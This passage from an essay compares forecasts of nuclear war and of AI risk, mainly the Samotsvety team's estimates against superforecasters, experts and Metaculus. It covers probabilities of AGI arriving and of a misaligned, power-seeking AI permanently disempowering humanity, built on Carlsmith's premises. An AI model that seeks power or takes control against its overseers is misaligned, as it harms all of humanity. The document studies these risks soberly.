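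The forecasts probably had more influence within EA. One commenter on the March post reported recommending a retroactive grant for the work through the Future Fund, and another, on the October post, wrote that it would save 80,000 Hours a lot of time. But when 80,000 Hours later published a guide to nuclear risk with a table of every estimate it could find since 2000, none of the eight entries came from Samotsvety. This may be because the table lists annual risks, while the team had mostly forecast the risk from a single crisis, one month at a time.

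### Whether the outcome tests the forecasts

Nobody used a nuclear weapon during the periods these forecasts covered, but that is almost no evidence of who was right. In March the team gave a 99.93% chance that the month would pass without a nuclear exchange, and Scoblic gave 99.90%. Their Brier scores on that question differ by less than a millionth. If every month were as tense as March 2022, London would have to survive for about 450 years before the evidence favoured the team's figure for the city over Scoblic's by twenty to one.

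One outcome is only a slightly better test of larger probabilities. A former senior US official had told Sempere that there was a 20% chance of Russia using nuclear weapons by the end of 2022. Sempere first thought this too high, but in October he regretted not having trusted the official more. Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Someone who had considered 20% and 5% equally plausible should now think the 5% estimate more likely to be right, but only by 54% to 46%.

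Betting does not solve the problem. When a reader suggested that the March estimate might be a hundred times too low, the team offered to bet $15,000 against $1,000 that there would be no nuclear exchange within a month. Such a bet can work even if the person who fears war expects to die in it, because that person gets the money immediately and pays it back with interest if there is no war. The reader replied that a hundred times was only an upper bound and asked about ten times instead. The offer showed that the team was serious, but even if the reader's highest figure had been correct, the team would have won about 93% of the time.

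The early steps are easier to test, which is a good reason to start where Scoblic did. People can make forecasts like his 5% for a conventional war about many crises, and if about 55 similar questions all ended without a war, the results would favour 5% over 10% by twenty to one. Such tests would not settle the argument about London, because the chance of escalation after a first nuclear strike can be checked only if someone launches one.

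## The AI forecasts and why other forecasters disagree

### The September 2022 survey

In 2022 the team worked through *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by Joe Carlsmith of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Lifland expected a lot of scepticism, but almost every member gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave 10% or more. When Lifland mentioned this in a book review, a reader asked for the numbers. The FTX Foundation, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November, separately asked for three forecasts. Eleven members answered. Samotsvety combined their forecasts by its usual method of trimming and averaging odds, and published the results in September.

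| Question | All 11 | Five not highly engaged in EA before joining | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring a catastrophe before APS-AI | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring a catastrophe before it | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI is developed by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
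| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

APS-AI is Carlsmith's term for AI with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. The 25% forecast assumes that no catastrophe happens before such AI is built, but it does not assume that anyone will build it by 2100. It covers only scenarios in which AI systems with unintended goals take power permanently.

The 38% forecast assumes that AGI arrives by 2070. It has no end date and covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The foundation defined AGI as AI that has as profound an effect on the world as cheap AI that could replace all human labour. Transformative AI is a similar idea, and its effects are usually compared to those of the industrial revolution.

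The two risk figures are roughly consistent. The team's estimated chance of AGI by 2070 must lie between its estimates for 2042 (32%) and 2100 (73%), and multiplying that range by 38% gives an overall risk of 12% to 28%.

Outsiders could check little else. The team gave only the range of answers to each question and published no reasons, because members lacked the time to write them. Lifland pointed readers to his own reasoning for a 35% chance of takeover, but nobody outside the team could tell why one member said 3% and another 91.5%.

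Lifland calculated the separate figures for five members to address concerns about in-group bias. If one ignores the trimming, the other six must have averaged roughly 40% for takeover and a little over 50% for existential catastrophe given AGI. Yet the five were slightly more confident than the whole group that transformative AI would arrive this century. An EA background therefore seems to be linked more to thinking advanced AI is dangerous than to expecting it to arrive. This evidence is weak because several of the five had become more involved in EA after joining.

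### The January 2023 update

Four months later Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked for new estimates for a literature review on when transformative AI might arrive. Eight Samotsvety members gave estimates. Their average date for a 10% chance of AGI was 2026, and for a 50% chance it was 2041. Their average probabilities of AGI were 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100.

AGI now meant a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to identify the AI and human contestants try hard to prove they are human. The contestants had to be in the top 5% for general knowledge and could consult experts. To pass, the AI had to convince at least half the judges that it was more human than at least a third of the contestants.

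Samotsvety acknowledged that judges might still identify an AI long after it had become extremely capable and valuable. It told members to follow the spirit of the definition, which avoided silly edge cases but let them forecast slightly different things. A reader objected that, conversely, an AI might pass the test yet have little economic effect, because of regulation or cost, and pose no threat.

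The team gave three reasons for its shorter timelines. Members had spent more time on the arguments, and had used the latest AI systems and seen what others were building with them. They had also moved away from rules such as Laplace's law towards thinking through progress year by year, including the chance of a war over Taiwan. But the team compared its new figures directly with the old ones, even though its definition had changed from AI that transforms the economy to AI that can pass for a well-informed human. The new standard is probably easier to meet, so the change may explain part of the shift.

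Other people used these dates more than the risk figures. Van der Merwe and Stafforini (2023) reported the update in issue #7 of their newsletter, *Future Matters*, alongside Epoch's review, which they considered the best summary of the subject. Stafforini had taken part in Samotsvety's discussions. The Forecasting Research Institute also included the dates in a comparison table published with the results of its tournament. Its matching table of AI risk estimates includes Carlsmith and Metaculus but not Samotsvety.

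### How far apart the forecasts are

That tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast risks to humanity, argued in teams and revised their numbers. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, counting a population below 5,000 as extinction. The superforecasters' median was 2.13% for AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, about half their figure for nuclear weapons. The AI experts' medians were 3% for extinction and 12% for the loss of more than 10% of humanity.

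Samotsvety's 25% is 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but the first is for an AI takeover and the second is for human extinction caused by AI. Some XPT forecasters doubted extinction because the logistics would be so difficult and AI would gain little from killing people in remote places. Those are good reasons to doubt extinction, but they hardly count against a takeover, because AI could take power permanently and leave most people alive.

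Good Judgment asked its superforecasters a much closer question. The FTX Future Fund started that project in 2022, so the same charity was behind both sets of forecasts. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over with a $231,000 contract. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the results.

| Forecasters | Outcome, if AGI arrives by 2070 | Probability |
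|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | Existential catastrophe from AI, no end date | 38% |
| Good Judgment superforecasters | Existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 | 6% |
| XPT AI experts | Human extinction by 2200 | 7% |
| XPT superforecasters | Human extinction by 2200 | 3% |

On the most closely matched pair of questions, Samotsvety's estimate is about six times that of the superforecasters. Wording may still explain some of the gap, since Good Judgment's question had an end date and covered only AGI that was out of control. But much of the gap probably reflects real disagreement.

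The forecasters also disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Hadshar reports that superforecasters surveyed after the XPT gave it a 13% chance by 2070. Samotsvety gave it a 32% chance within 20 years, more than twice the probability in less than half the time. Definitions cannot explain this gap, because the survey defined AGI in almost the same words as the FTX Foundation had.

Superforecasters did not agree with each other either. In a final round in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Good Judgment's group gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for AI that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three other tests. They evidently thought AI could pass such tests well before it could replace human labour.

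Every figure in the table assumes AGI by 2070, so timelines do not explain the disagreement about danger. Carlsmith's report gives a better idea of where superforecasters are more optimistic, because it splits the risk into six premises, each conditional on the ones before.

| Premise | Carlsmith's original report | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| APS-AI is possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
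| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows into permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability | 5% | 1% |

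The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did, 42% compared with his 21%. They expected capable AI that is hard to make safe, but they were far more confident than he was that it would not do great damage, or that people would stop it before it took over. The last premise is partly an ethical question about how bad it would be for humanity to lose power for good, and forecasting skill is little help in answering it. Without that premise, the combined probability is about 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters.

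The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of their estimates for the individual premises, a mismatch like the one in Samotsvety's nuclear forecasts. Lifland thought the premises themselves made the risk look too small. He argued in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that they treat safety as avoiding a catastrophe. He preferred to ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, since many things may have to go right to get there. Sempere was less sure that the method was at fault. He wanted to give some weight to the possibility that a list of steps produces low numbers because the danger really does require several things to go wrong.

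Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little, because the superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him much and he doubted that their track record was strong evidence about such distant events. But he accepted that he had to lower it somewhat, since higher estimates from them would have made him more confident. By the same reasoning, anyone who became more worried on learning that good forecasters at Samotsvety said 25% should become less worried on learning that other good forecasters said about 1%.

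### Time spent, recruitment and incentives

The public forecasts on Metaculus, where anyone could take part, were also far below Samotsvety's, at 1.9% for extinction from AI by 2100 and about 4% for an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people. Lifland gave them little weight because he thought the site rewarded quick forecasts on many questions. He also guessed that fewer than 20% of the people forecasting AI there had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report.

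On AI risk, he gave the most weight to individuals with great judgement who had thought about it for a very long time, such as Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, who had modelled when transformative AI might arrive. Samotsvety and superforecasters came next, followed in fourth place by AI experts with good judgement who had spent less time forecasting the risk, though he was unsure where to rank these experts. He gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers, whose views he considered incoherent.

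Differences in time spent do not explain the gap between Samotsvety and superforecasters. Good Judgment's reviewers worked through the same report as Samotsvety and still arrived at 1%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a more direct test from April and May 2023. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, read, argued and forecast for eight weeks. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours, and their median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group spent a median of 31 hours, and their median estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Everyone in the worried group was an expert in the field, so they may have done most of their thinking beforehand, but a lack of effort can't explain the sceptics' low estimates.

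Each group understood the other's arguments and could summarise them well. Both thought AI would very probably exceed humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the worried group), but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues trace this gap partly to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group had in mind the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

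Recruitment is a more serious problem for Samotsvety. Its 25% estimate matches the starting figure of the worried group, which was recruited through Open Philanthropy staff and the wider EA community. In the XPT, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to an EA meetup. But the five Samotsvety members without a strong EA background gave 23%, compared with 6% for Good Judgment's superforecasters, so EA membership probably explains only part of the difference.

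Sempere, one of the eleven forecasters, described a subtler bias in a January 2023 essay. A small, clever community had spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no comparable group had spent as long developing arguments against this view. He quoted a discussion within Samotsvety in which a member compared this to Christian apologetics. People who find the conclusion absurd move on, so nobody writes the best case against it. One side then seems to have all the good arguments, even to a fair-minded newcomer. Other members offered counterarguments, which he did not reproduce. His own probability of doom was about 10%.

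This also counts against Lifland's way of judging Metaculus. People who read a long report on AI risk are more likely to have already found the subject plausible, so requiring forecasters to have read one favors those who were already concerned, as well as those who put in more effort. Good Judgment avoided some of this bias by paying for the reviews.

All of these forecasters had weak incentives to be accurate. No one can be rewarded for correctly predicting the end of the world, and Samotsvety's members had only their reputations at stake. For dates after 2030, the XPT rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. Those who did this best also gave lower risk estimates, and the top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for AI extinction. Hadshar notes that superforecasters were better than experts at this only when predicting other superforecasters, a small group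 who talk to each other a lot. A high score may therefore reflect familiarity with the group's opinions more than insight into AI.

### Whether short-range skill carries over

Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, explains why a good record on one-year questions might mislead. Forecasters learn to assume that things will change more slowly than people expect, which is useful over months but possibly harmful over decades. They also usually score better if they ignore rare disasters. A catastrophe with a 2% chance each year takes 50 years on average to arrive, and in every year without one, a forecaster who says 2% gets a slightly worse Brier score (0.0004) than one who says 0% (0).

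There is little evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts. Sempere quotes Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. He also cites a later study in which experts forecasting slow-moving variables over 25 years had a Brier score of 0.07, which is fairly good. AI has not been slow-moving, so the second result gives little reason to trust long-range AI forecasts.

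The XPT has since provided a partial test. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, scored 38 questions that had resolved. On the four AI benchmarks among them, AI systems did better than superforecasters or AI experts had expected. The two groups had given the actual results average probabilities of 9.7% and 24.6%, respectively. For a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

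The superforecasters seem to have expected slow change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts on the subject expected $3.50, and it actually cost $7.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The AI results are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' late dates for AGI. The results are a weaker reason to distrust their low estimates of the danger, because even superforecasters who assumed AGI by 2070 put the danger at only 3% or 6%. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and how worried they were about long-term risks. This is a problem for both Samotsvety and the superforecasters, who ask readers to trust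 their forecasts of distant risks largely because their near-term forecasts did well.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Samotsvety gave AGI only about a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, the earliest date in its forecast. That year is almost over, but if AGI doesn't arrive by then, it would not discredit such a low estimate. The instruction to follow the spirit of the definition also makes it hard to say exactly what would count as AGI.

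In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI, eight years before Samotsvety's 2041. They defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Their median date for a 25% chance was 2030, close to Samotsvety's estimate of a 31% chance by that year.

Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, the same as Samotsvety's 2022 figure for AI takeover. This is not independent support for Samotsvety's figure, because they were attending a meeting for people who work on these risks, and a critic complained that the organisers had invited them partly for sharing a particular outlook. The match mainly shows that Samotsvety's estimate is close to the views of AI safety professionals and far from those of most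 superforecasters.

A clearer test of the dates will come in 2030. XPT superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%. Samotsvety gave 31%, but under a different definition. If the definitions are close enough to compare, a "yes" would favour Samotsvety over the superforecasters by about 31 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.4 to 1.
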